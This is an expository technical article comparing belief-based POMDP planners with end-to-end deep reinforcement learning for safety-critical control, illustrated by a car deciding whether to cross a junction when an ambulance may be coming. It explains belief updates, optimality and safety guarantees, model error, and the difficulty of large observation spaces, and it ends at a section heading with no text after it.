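# Belief-based planning and end-to-end deep reinforcement learning for safety-critical control: interpretability, guarantees and predictability

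## The control problem and the two ways of solving it

Belief-based planning and end-to-end deep reinforcement learning are two ways to build a controller, the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions, when the sensors reveal only part of what matters. At a junction, for example, a building hides the cross street from a car, and traffic noise may drown out a siren. A belief-based planner works from an explicit probability model of the world and tracks how likely each possible situation is. An end-to-end deep reinforcement learning policy is a neural network that learns by trial and error to map raw sensor data to actions. The choice between them matters most in safety-critical control, where a wrong action can injure or kill people.

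Both methods address the same problem, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it further. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected that work to artificial intelligence, and opens with the example of a robot lost in an office building.

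### States, observations and beliefs

A POMDP consists of:

- a set of states s, each of which settles everything relevant to the task (where the car is, what colour the light is, whether an ambulance is coming);
- a set of actions a, such as waiting or crossing;
- transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that scores action a in state s;
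- an observation space, the set of all observations z that the sensors could deliver;
- an observation model O(z|s), the probability of observation z in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward t steps in the future counts for only γᵗ of its face value.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. The controller never has access to the state itself. It has the history, which is the record of all observations and actions so far. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each history, and its value is the expected total of discounted rewards from following it:

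V(π) = E( Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) )

Solving a POMDP means finding a policy whose value is as high as possible, or close to it.

Histories are hard to plan with because they grow at every step, so a planner replaces the history with a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible current states. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that once the planner has it, no further detail about the past would improve the estimate of the current state or raise the expected reward. The most probable state alone would be a poorer summary because it leaves out the degree of uncertainty, which can affect the best action. For example, a robot that is lost may do best to stop and look for a landmark.

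After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(z|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s, a) b(s) / Pr(z|b, a)

The sum carries the old probabilities forward through the transition model to give a prediction before the new observation comes in. The factor O(z|s′) then raises the weight of states in which z was likely and lowers the weight of the others. The denominator is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

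A belief-based controller has two parts, a state estimator that performs this update and a policy that assigns an action to each belief. The update is routine arithmetic if the state space is small. Most of the planner's work goes into computing the policy, either in advance or, during operation, for the current belief.

### A car at a junction

*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a car that must judge a traffic light from camera images and listen for an ambulance with an audio sensor. A simplified version, in which the light is already green and the numbers are invented, can be solved by hand.

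Suppose an ambulance is approaching with probability 0.1. At each step, a siren detector fires with probability 0.9 if there is an ambulance and 0.2 if there is none. The ambulance neither appears nor goes away while the car listens, so the transition model leaves the belief unchanged and only the observation model updates it.

When the detector fires, the weight for "ambulance" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the weight for "no ambulance" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the new belief in an ambulance is 0.09/0.27, or 0.33. The belief is this low, even though the detector catches nine ambulances in ten, because ambulances are rare here and false alarms are common. A second alarm raises the belief to 0.69. If the detector had been silent the first time, the weights would have been 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the belief would have dropped to 0.014.

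To act on these beliefs, the car needs rewards. Suppose the reward is +1 for a clear crossing, −20 for crossing an ambulance's path, and 0 for waiting. If the car believes an ambulance is coming with probability b, the expected reward of crossing is (1 − b) − 20b = 1 − 21b. This is higher than the reward for waiting only if b is below 1/21, or about 0.048.

| Readings so far | Belief in an ambulance | Expected reward of crossing now |
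|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | −1.1 |
| alarm | 0.33 | −6.0 |
| alarm, alarm | 0.69 | −13.5 |
| silence | 0.014 | +0.71 |
| alarm, alarm, silence | 0.22 | −3.6 |

So the car should cross only if its belief is below 1/21. Even then, waiting may be better, because this threshold compares crossing now with never crossing, and waiting brings another reading. From the starting belief of 0.1, listening once and crossing only on silence has an expected value of 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 before discounting, compared with −1.1 for crossing at once. Even at a belief of 0.014, with a discount factor of 0.95, taking one more reading is worth about 0.72, compared with 0.71 for crossing immediately. A planner that looks ahead finds these differences without being told to gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the POMDP framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions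 that inform the controller, since in general every action does both.

In a problem with movement, the transition model matters as well. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical, and a robot is equally likely to start in any of them. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If there is no square in that direction, it stays put. If the robot tries to move east once and does not observe the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries again and still does not observe the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has not observed anything that distinguishes the three squares, yet it is now probably in the last one, because from either of the others it would probably have moved elsewhere.

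These calculations all assume a correct model. Kaelbling and colleagues state that planning in their sense starts from "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. If the siren detector catches only six ambulances in ten, the correct belief after silence is 0.053 and crossing is a mistake, but a car with the wrong model still computes 0.014 and crosses. Similarly, the second alarm counts in full only if the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. If a faulty burglar alarm nearby sets the detector off every time, two alarms are hardly better evidence than one.

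### Learning a policy from raw sensor data

Reinforcement learning also uses rewards but does not need T or O. The designer supplies a neural network, which is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, and an environment for trying out actions. The network takes sensor data as input and outputs an action, a probability for each action, or a Q-value for each action, which estimates the long-run reward that the action would bring.

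Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to train a deep network in this way to control something directly from raw pixels. Their network took in screen images from Atari video games, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and gave one Q-value for each valid action. The reward was the change in the game score, cut down to +1, 0 or −1. During training the program usually chose the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes chose at random, always at the start and one time in ten after the first million frames. It stored each step (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a memory of the latest million frames, drew random batches of 32 steps from it, and adjusted the network to make its estimates more consistent with what had happened. In its simplest form the adjustment is:

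Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) )

Here h is the history or the part of it the network receives, r is the reward, h′ is the history one step later, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α is a small step size. Each update moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Other algorithms skip the Q-values and directly raise the probabilities of actions that preceded high rewards.

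In the junction example, the training loop would run through a great many simulated approaches. Early on, the simulated car would drive into the path of many ambulances, and each reward of −20 would lower the estimated value of crossing after the sounds and images that came before it. Nobody would have to specify how often a siren detector fires, or even that sirens exist.

In *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023) define "end-to-end" learning as training several neural modules together with backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back to the parameters that contributed to it. Training therefore adjusts the layers that process the image to improve the reward, without giving them a separate target such as "red traffic light".

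Driving became an early test of this approach outside games. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road using one forward camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the value of a situation corresponded to the expected distance travelled before an intervention. More recent systems use much larger inputs. The network in *ME³-BEV* (2025) receives images from six cameras, over 800,000 numbers at each step, and outputs steering and acceleration. The paper calls the task a "model-free POMDP" because the transition and observation functions are often not available in closed form. *PerlAD*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also treats driving as a POMDP, and its reward includes −50 for hitting a pedestrian,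 −30 for hitting a vehicle and −10 for hitting a traffic cone.

An end-to-end policy therefore does not need the kind of model a planner uses, with a table or formula for T and O. This avoids a lot of work when z is a camera image, because an observation model would have to assign a probability to every image the camera might take. The policy still has to learn by trial and error, and Kendall and colleagues relied on a human ready to grab the controls while it did. Gao and colleagues instead built a simplified simulation from recorded drives, in which a second network predicts how other road users will respond to the car's plan. This simulation is itself a model with its own errors, although the trained policy does not use it when choosing an action.

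An end-to-end policy also does not output a belief. In the junction example, an exact Q-value of −6 for crossing would reveal the belief, since 1 − 21b = −6 only at b = 1/3. This works because there is a single hidden fact and the rewards are known. With several hidden facts, many different beliefs lead to the same Q-value, and a trained network's estimates are not exact however many hidden facts there are.

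### Memory without beliefs

The junction also shows why a policy needs some memory. After two alarms and then silence, the belief in an ambulance is still 0.22, compared with 0.014 in the other case that ended in silence. A network whose only input is the latest reading cannot distinguish the two cases, so it will cross in both or in neither.

The simplest remedy is to stack frames, which means giving the network the last few observations together. Mnih and colleagues used the last four screens, enough to show which way a ball is moving. The network receives nothing from before the earliest frame. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next and updates it with every observation. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) added a recurrent layer to the Atari network and gave it one screen at a time.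 The recurrent network coped with a version of Pong in which the screen went blank at random half the time. However, they found that recurrence had no systematic advantage in learning to play when both designs had the same length of history.

An agent given memory does not necessarily learn to use it. In one experiment in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), agents with a stack of 32 frames reacted to their input just as strongly as agents that had only the current observation, though the benefit of stacking varied with the implementation. The type of memory also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) replaced a standard recurrent unit with one that uses complex numbers and left the rest of the agent unchanged. On some tasks, the reward rose to two or three times that of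 the baselines. One was RockSample, in which a rover has to combine repeated noisy readings of whether a rock is worth collecting, much as the car combines siren readings.

The hidden state of a recurrent network serves the same purpose as a belief, and the two can come to resemble each other. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on small problems with known models, so the correct beliefs could be computed or approximated for comparison. As training went on, the hidden states carried more information about the parts of the belief that mattered for the task. The network may well contain something like a belief, but as an unlabelled pattern of numbers, and the researchers needed the true model and an additional network to measure how closely the hidden states and beliefs were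 related.

### Designs between the two extremes

Many controllers belong to neither pure type. Schäfers and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a separately trained image classifier supplies probabilities for a planner's belief update. The policy in *DriveZero* (2026) is learned by reinforcement, but its inputs are the positions of up to 96 road users over five frames, a map, and the states of the traffic lights, so another component has to find those road users in the camera images. Gao and colleagues use a network that goes from camera images to a path and a speed, but it also detects objects and maps lane markings. It learns the path by imitating recorded driving and the speed mainly through rewards. Model-based reinforcement learning is also a mixed case, since it estimates the transitions and rewards from data and then uses the estimates to find a policy.

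A system's label is therefore a poor guide to what its results show. If a planner gets its probabilities from a neural classifier, its success is partly due to deep learning. Good results from a policy that receives a clean list of road users are not evidence that it can handle large observation spaces.

### The claim and its five parts

Schäfers and colleagues give the usual case for planners in their introduction. They write that people often struggle to explain what a deep reinforcement learning agent does, that nothing guarantees how it will behave, and that its performance is unpredictable, so it is a poor fit for safety-critical settings. They say planning methods produce results that are often easier for people to interpret, offer "guarantees on optimality", and find better policies than end-to-end learning does. However, they add that belief-based methods work only for smaller state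 and action spaces and cannot currently handle massive observation spaces.

The two halves of this comparison do not quite match, because the learned agents lack guarantees on behaviour, while the planners have guarantees on optimality. Readers also have to infer from the passage that planners are predictable, since it only describes the learned agents as unpredictable. It is better to assess interpretability, optimality guarantees, safety guarantees, predictability and policy quality separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

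Interpretability is how well a person can find out why the controller chose an action. The junction planner is easy to interpret: it waited because its belief, 0.33, was above the threshold of 0.048. But the decision of the car with the wrong detector model is just as easy to explain, and that car crossed when it should have waited, so a clear explanation does not show that the action was right.

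Some planning algorithms come with an optimality guarantee, a proved bound on how far a policy's value falls below the best possible value in the given model. A safety guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the system never reaches an unsafe state, or reaches one with at most a stated probability. An optimality guarantee does not imply a safety guarantee, as the junction example shows. Under the stated rewards, a car gains by crossing at a belief of 0.014, but it will drive into an ambulance's path about once in every 73 such crossings. To set the threshold at one in a thousand, the designer would have to change the penalty from −20 to −999. Optimality is always relative to a chosen reward, and proving it does not show that the reward was chosen well.

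Predictability is how well someone can foresee the controller's behaviour in new runs, in new situations and after retraining. A trained network that always takes its highest-valued action is perfectly predictable in a narrow sense, because the same input and memory always produce the same action. This does not establish how it will respond to an input unlike any in its training, or whether a second network trained by the same procedure would respond the same way. Similarly, a proof that a planner is optimal does not establish how it will respond to observations that its model leaves out.

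A policy's quality is the reward it actually earns, and directly comparing the two kinds of controller is the natural way to measure it. Such a comparison measures average reward, using tasks and rewards that the experimenters chose. At the junction, a policy that listens once and crosses only if it hears nothing earns 0.52 on average before discounting, while a policy that never crosses earns 0. The first policy scores higher, but it also meets an ambulance in one approach out of a hundred.

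## What optimality guarantees for belief-based planners promise

To prove an optimality guarantee, a planner has to compare its policy with the best possible one. Because the best policy isn't known in advance, the planner computes upper and lower bounds on that policy's value. Both bounds rely on how value depends on belief.

### The value of a belief

At the junction, b is the probability the planner assigns to there being an ambulance. Never crossing is worth 0, and crossing now is worth 1 − 21b. Plotted against b, the value of every plan is a straight line, even if the plan depends on later readings. Each plan has a fixed expected reward in each hidden state, and its value is the average of these rewards, weighted by b and 1 − b.

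| Plan (discount factor 0.95) | Value if clear | Value if ambulance | Value at belief b | Best of the three when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 1 | −20 | 1 − 21b | b is below 0.013 |
| Take one reading, cross only on silence | 0.76 | −1.90 | 0.76 − 2.66b | b is between 0.013 and 0.286 |
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | 0 | b is above 0.286 |

The best value at any belief is the height of the highest line there. With more than two states the lines become planes, which planners store as lists of numbers called α-vectors, one number per state:

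V(b) = max over α of Σₛ α(s) b(s)

A maximum of straight lines bends upwards, so a free reading can never lower the expected value. At the junction's starting belief of 0.1, for example, a free reading raises the expected value from 0 to 0.52.

The difficulty is the number of lines. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2005) shows that, in the worst case, each further step of planning raises the number of lines to the power of the number of observations, then multiplies the result by the number of actions. With two actions and two possible readings, the junction has 2 one-step plans, 8 two-step plans, 128 three-step plans, 32,768 four-step plans and over two billion five-step plans. A planner can discard any line that is below the others everywhere, but in the worst case too many remain.

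### Bounds that close in on the best value

Point-based planners avoid computing the full set of lines by improving the value only at selected beliefs. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced one such planner, HSVI, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best value. The lower bound consists of α-vectors for plans the planner has already found. The upper bound starts from the optimistic assumption that the controller will see the hidden state from now on.

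At the junction, the lower bound starts at 0, because the car can always wait. The upper bound starts at 1 − b, because a car that could see everything would earn 1 on a clear road and 0 otherwise. At the starting belief of 0.1, the best value lies between 0 and 0.9. HSVI then searches forward, at each belief choosing the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. On the way back, it updates both bounds at every belief it visited. A shortened search that covers only one silent reading narrows the interval to between 0.49 and 0.81.

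Choosing the action with the highest upper bound matters for the proof. If that action is poor, further search will lower its upper bound until another action's is higher. A search that always followed the highest lower bound might never examine the better action.

HSVI stops when the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the optimal value at the starting belief is at most a chosen ε. The policy it returns has an expected value within ε of optimal from that belief. If HSVI is interrupted earlier, the current gap still bounds the loss. The ε guarantee covers only the starting belief. From any other belief, the loss is bounded by the gap there, which may be much wider.

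Smith and Simmons also proved that HSVI finishes within a limited number of updates. For the junction problem, which has two hidden states, their formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁶ updates at ε = 0.01. They call the limit conservative and report that the algorithm is much faster in practice. The proof therefore establishes that the gap will close, but only running the planner shows whether it closes in a useful time.

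Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), in *SARSOP*, kept the two bounds but concentrated the search on beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. These are usually a small part of all reachable beliefs, but identifying them exactly requires solving the problem. The paper shows that, given a suitable set of points covering these beliefs, a planner can find a near-optimal value in time polynomial in the size of the set. It also shows that without the set, approximating the value to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard, even when a small set exists. SARSOP therefore chooses which beliefs to search heuristically and uses the bounds to check the result.

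### Worst-case difficulty and the role of discounting

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and all known methods for problems this hard take exponential time in the worst case. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* concludes that, in practice, exact planning cannot solve many problems with only a few states, actions and observations.

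Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that when the horizon has no limit, some basic questions are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. One is whether any policy can reach a goal with more than a given probability. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) note in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that undecidability affects undiscounted infinite-horizon planning in general.

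Discounting makes approximate guarantees possible because it makes the distant future almost irrelevant. At the junction, the best continuation is always worth between 0 and 1. After 90 steps, its value is multiplied by 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 0.01, so a planner that ignores everything later misjudges the total value by less than 0.01. A finite search is therefore enough in principle, a result that *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* traces to Satia and Lave in 1973. Discounting also makes repeated updates to a planner's value estimates converge, because each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. These guarantees are consistent with the hardness results, since a search tree 90 steps deep is far too large to build.

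### Guarantees for planning during operation

HSVI and SARSOP compute a policy in advance. Other planners run during operation and search only from the current belief, which avoids planning for situations that never arise. They have to act before the search is complete, so the important guarantees are those that hold when time runs out.

Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, which represents the belief by a collection of sampled states. It draws a state from the collection, simulates a possible future, and repeats this many times, recording the average reward after each history. Within the simulations, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

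V(ha) + c √( log N(h) / N(ha) )

where h is the history, V(ha) is the average reward so far after taking a, and N counts visits. The square root is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its size. POMCP needs only a simulator that can produce samples, and not a table of probabilities.

Silver and Veness's theorem is that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows without limit, but it gives no bound on the loss after any particular number. The proof also relies on an earlier analysis of the UCT search rule, which Shah and Xie (2019) found incomplete in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The UCT analysis assumes that the averages in the tree settle much faster than is likely when the search keeps changing its behaviour further down the tree. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) calls the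 original UCT proof incorrect for a related reason, its assumption of independence. Shah and Xie restored the convergence result for fully observed problems by replacing the logarithm in the bonus with a polynomial.

Convergence can still take impractically long. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed a chain of D decisions in which leaving early gives a high reward, leaving later gives a lower one, and only staying to the very end gives the maximum of 1. The rewards found along the way therefore steer the search towards leaving early. For a chain of 32 decisions, their formula gives at least 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations before one polynomial version of UCT first finds the best path, whereas checking every path would take about four billion. The example is artificial, and POMCP often does well on large test problems, but a guarantee of convergence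 in the limit does not rule out such cases.

DESPOT, by Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), has a guarantee for a finite amount of sampling. It draws K scenarios, each of which is a starting state plus a sequence of random numbers that settles every later chance event. The search tree then needs branches only for observations that occur in these scenarios. A plan could fit the sampled scenarios well by luck, so DESPOT subtracts a penalty for the size of the plan. The theorem compares the resulting policy π̂ with any other policy π:

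V(π̂) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) · V(π) − error

This holds with probability at least 1 − τ, where the designer chooses α and τ between 0 and 1. The error shrinks as K and the search depth increase, but grows with the size of the policy π and the number of actions and observations. So a modest number of scenarios can be enough if some small policy is nearly optimal.

The bound is loose at the junction. The theorem assumes rewards of at least 0, which the designer can arrange by adding 20 to every reward, but never crossing then has a value of 400, and the factor in front of V(π) applies to all of it. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would take billions of scenarios. Ye and colleagues found that as few as 500 worked well on some large problems. This is good experimental evidence for the method, but the theorem does not guarantee that a planner using 500 scenarios will perform well.

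*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2025) provides deterministic guarantees rather than probabilistic ones. The planner adds up the exact probabilities of the futures it has examined and assumes the best or the worst possible reward for all the rest. This gives upper and lower bounds on each action's value that are valid whenever the search stops. If one action's upper bound falls below another's lower bound, the planner can permanently discard the first action. If only one action remains, it is optimal.

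Suppose the junction car may take one reading and must then decide, rewards are not discounted, and the search has examined only the silent outcome. That outcome contributes 0.52 to the value of waiting. The alarm outcome has probability 0.27 and could be worth anywhere from −20 to 1, so the value of waiting lies between −4.88 and 0.79. The planner cannot yet discard crossing immediately, because its value of −1.1 falls inside this interval. But if the designer specifies that the car can always earn 0 by staying put, the lower bound on waiting rises to 0.52, and the planner can discard crossing without examining the alarm outcome.

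Better bounds did not always lead to better decisions in Barenboim and Indelman's experiments. On Tiger, a small test problem about listening at two doors before opening one, a version of POMCP that used the bounds to guide search averaged 1.53 over 15 steps, compared with −5.59 for ordinary POMCP. On a navigation problem, it scored 61, compared with 68 for ordinary POMCP. Barenboim and Indelman attribute the lower score to the time it spends excluding extreme outcomes that rarely occur. They allowed up to an hour per run when measuring how long the planner took to prove an action optimal. A car at a junction would usually have to act sooner, while the bounds still overlap.

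| Planner | What the theorem promises | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| HSVI, SARSOP | The loss at the starting belief is at most the computed gap | Finite sets of states, actions and observations; known probabilities and rewards; discount factor below 1 |
| POMCP | Values converge to the optimum as simulations go to infinity | Correct current belief; finite horizon; suitable c; accurate simulator |
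| DESPOT | The loss stays within a bound with probability at least 1 − τ | Bounded rewards; finite sets of actions and observations; the best penalised plan in the sampled tree |
| Barenboim and Indelman | The optimal value lies between the computed bounds whenever the search stops | Discrete states, actions and observations; known starting, transition and observation probabilities; finite horizon, or discounting with an extra term |

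DESPOT's bound does not apply to continuous observation spaces, as Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*. This condition on observations matters for cameras and other rich sensors.

### Optimal plans that accept danger

Even a perfect planner maximises only expected reward, so a junction car that can take just one reading will cross if that reading is silent, despite a 1.4% risk. If it can take any number of readings, it does better to wait for a second silent one, which lowers the risk to 0.17%. It then crosses, even though it has calculated the remaining risk correctly, because crossing now is worth 0.96 and waiting another step would be worth less than 0.95 even if it brought perfect information.

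Discounting, which makes approximate guarantees possible, can make matters worse by reducing the weight of later accidents. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of −20 that arrives 60 steps from now counts as about −0.9 today. A planner that makes ten decisions per second would give this little weight to a collision six seconds away.

A chance constraint addresses the problem directly by limiting the planner to plans whose probability of an accident stays below a stated limit. The planner still maximises expected reward among those plans. The following table applies this constraint to junction plans that cross after a given number of silent readings in a row and otherwise never cross. Its last two columns show the results if the siren detector catches only six ambulances in ten, instead of the nine in ten assumed in the model.

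| Silences required | Expected value in the model | Collisions per 1,000 approaches in the model | Expected value with the weaker detector | Collisions per 1,000 approaches with the weaker detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 10 | −0.08 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.23 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 2.6 |

Maximising expected value selects two silences. Limiting collisions to one in 10,000 approaches selects three and reduces the expected value from 0.50 to 0.39. The designer can see how much expected value is lost to the added safety, and no longer has to find a penalty that happens to produce the right behaviour.

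Accident probabilities are harder to bound than discounted rewards, because a collision counts in full no matter when it happens. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) addresses the closely related problem of maximising the probability of reaching a target. Without discounting, HSVI's usual updates can leave the upper bound stuck. If a cycle of actions leads back to the same beliefs, each belief in the cycle can keep its optimistic value because the next belief has the same value. The paper's algorithm occasionally solves the explored part of the problem exactly, which lets the upper bound fall again.

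Another option is to change what the planner maximises. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* replaces the expected total reward X with the entropic risk measure, −(1/β) ln E(exp(−βX)), which gives more weight to bad outcomes as β increases. With β = 0.1 and no discounting, crossing after one silence is still slightly better than never crossing (0.05 against 0). With β = 0.2, the value of crossing drops to −1.7, so the car does not cross. The choice of β matters as much as the choice of penalty did, and β is less intuitive than a limit on collisions.

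### Guarantees in a wrong model

The bounds also hold only in the planner's model. The gap between them can shrink to zero while the model is badly wrong, because both bounds come from the same probabilities. The chance constraint also holds only in the model. The plan that requires three silences meets the limit of one collision in 10,000 approaches in the model, but with the weaker detector it causes 64 on the road.

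A standard argument limits how much reward a given error can cost. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability of what happens next. Imagine the same policy running in the model and in the world side by side. The probability that the two runs have separated by step t is at most tδ, and after that their rewards can differ by at most the full range of rewards, R, at each step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

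|V in the world − V in the model| ≤ δ R Σₜ t γᵗ = δ R γ/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 400 at γ = 0.95 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. A policy that is optimal in the wrong model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, since the model may overestimate the value of the first and underestimate that of the second. With the junction's reward range of 21, an error of 1% and γ = 0.95, the possible loss is about 160, although the best plan there can earn at most 1.

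This is a worst case, and real losses are often much smaller. The junction car makes only one risky decision, so its errors do not accumulate over hundreds of steps. Even so, with the weaker detector, the one-silence plan loses 0.08 instead of gaining 0.49, and the car would have done better never to cross.

Robust planning replaces the single model with a set of models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. Hudák and colleagues do this for a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. Their method trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning and converts it into a controller with finitely many memory states. It then finds the model in which that controller performs worst and adds this model to the next round of training. If the junction planner's set includes a model for each detector, the best plan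 in the table is to wait for three silences, with a worst-case value of 0.29.

With the weaker detector, the three-silence plan still causes more than six collisions per 1,000 approaches, so a plan with a robust value still needs a limit on accidents. Robustness also covers only the models in the set. If none of them includes an ambulance driving without its siren, the plan has no protection against one.

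### Guarantees for learned policies

Reinforcement learning has convergence theorems too. Table-based Q-learning reaches the optimal values if the learner sees the full state and keeps trying every action in every state, there are finitely many states and actions, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof relies on discounting to shrink errors, just as it does in planners.

Hidden states and deep networks break these conditions. If the table has one row for each history, the learner hardly ever returns to the same row. If it has one row for each observation, different hidden states share a row, and the learned values may not be optimal for any of them. A deep network replaces the table and generalises across situations, so an update for one situation also changes its estimates for many others. Errors are then no longer guaranteed to shrink, and in some known examples they grow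 without limit. Even after training, according to Hudák and colleagues, the exact value of a recurrent policy is generally intractable to compute, so developers usually estimate it from simulated runs.

*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) describes earlier algorithms that are guaranteed to learn a POMDP model from a reasonable amount of data for a broad class of problems. These algorithms assume an exact planner, which is unrealistic given the hardness results. In the worst case, the data they require may also grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

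Tan and Xu's own algorithm combines practical parts. It fits a model to its experience, tracks the belief with J sampled states, and searches d steps ahead using N simulations per action. Beyond the search depth it uses a shortcut called QMDP, which assumes that the hidden state will become visible after the next action. They proved a bound on the total reward lost over T steps of learning and acting, relative to an optimal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has four parts:

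- a cost of learning and exploring that grows as T^(3/4);
- an error from tracking the belief with samples, which falls as J increases;
- an error from simulation, proportional to T/√N for a fixed depth;
- an error from the QMDP shortcut, proportional to γ^(d+1) T.

The average loss per step from learning therefore falls only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much experience. The other three parts do not shrink with experience, and the designer can reduce them only by using more computation. The bound also includes the loss from the random actions that the algorithm takes to learn, but it does not prevent those actions.

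The theorem needs two strong assumptions. The first is that every observation is possible in every state, with a probability density between fixed positive limits. The siren detector satisfies this, since it can sound an alarm or stay silent whether or not there is an ambulance. The second is that the transitions mix, which means that whatever the current state and action, there is at least a fixed positive probability that the next state is drawn from the same common distribution. The junction does not satisfy this, because the ambulance neither appears nor leaves.

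The mixing assumption suits safety-critical control poorly because it cannot hold in a system where crashes are permanent and some actions are safe. If a crash is permanent, only crashed states can follow it. The shared distribution must then contain only crashed states, so every action in every state would need a minimum probability of causing a crash.

Tan and Xu report that only one of their experiments, a modified version of Tiger, meets all the assumptions. In it, the simulation error fell as N^(−0.50) and the QMDP error fell by a factor of 0.80 per level of search, both as predicted. The errors from learning and belief tracking fell faster than the theorem requires. Their deep learning experiments use neural models without belief-tree search, and they present the ones with simulated robots as demonstrations outside the theory. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with either its positions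 or its velocities hidden, the original version learned a high-scoring policy within a few thousand steps, but the policy collapsed when they let it run to 49,200 steps. A corrected version that updated its policy less often averaged scores between 800 and 900 late in training, when the original's had fallen to about −400 or lower.

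## Why planners struggle with large observation spaces

At the junction, the planner had to prepare for only two possible observations, an alarm or silence. A camera can produce vastly more, which creates three problems. The search tree gets too many branches, the sampled states are spread so thinly that each branch holds only one, and nobody can write down the observation model O(z|s) for images. Planners now have good remedies for the first two problems, but the third is much harder to deal with.

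### Too many branches

In a full search tree, each belief has one branch for every combination of action and observation. With 5 actions and 10 observations, each belief leads to 50 others, and the fifth level contains 50⁵, or about 312 million, beliefs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸², values, so a planner could not list even the first level.

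Sampling limits the size of the search tree regardless of how many observations are possible. DESPOT keeps only the branches that its K sampled scenarios reach. *Social Navigation Planning Based on People's Awareness of Robots* (2018) gives the size of its tree as on the order of |A|ᴴK beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the height of the tree. With 5 actions, 5 levels and 500 scenarios, that is about 1.6 million beliefs, whether the observations come from a siren detector or a camera.

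Designers can also discretise the observation space by treating similar observations as identical. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) describes a problem with uniform grids: a fine grid leaves so many observations that planning is slow, while a coarse one merges observations that call for different decisions. Even a crude grid is too fine for images, because reducing each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image to black or white still leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

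### One sampled state per branch

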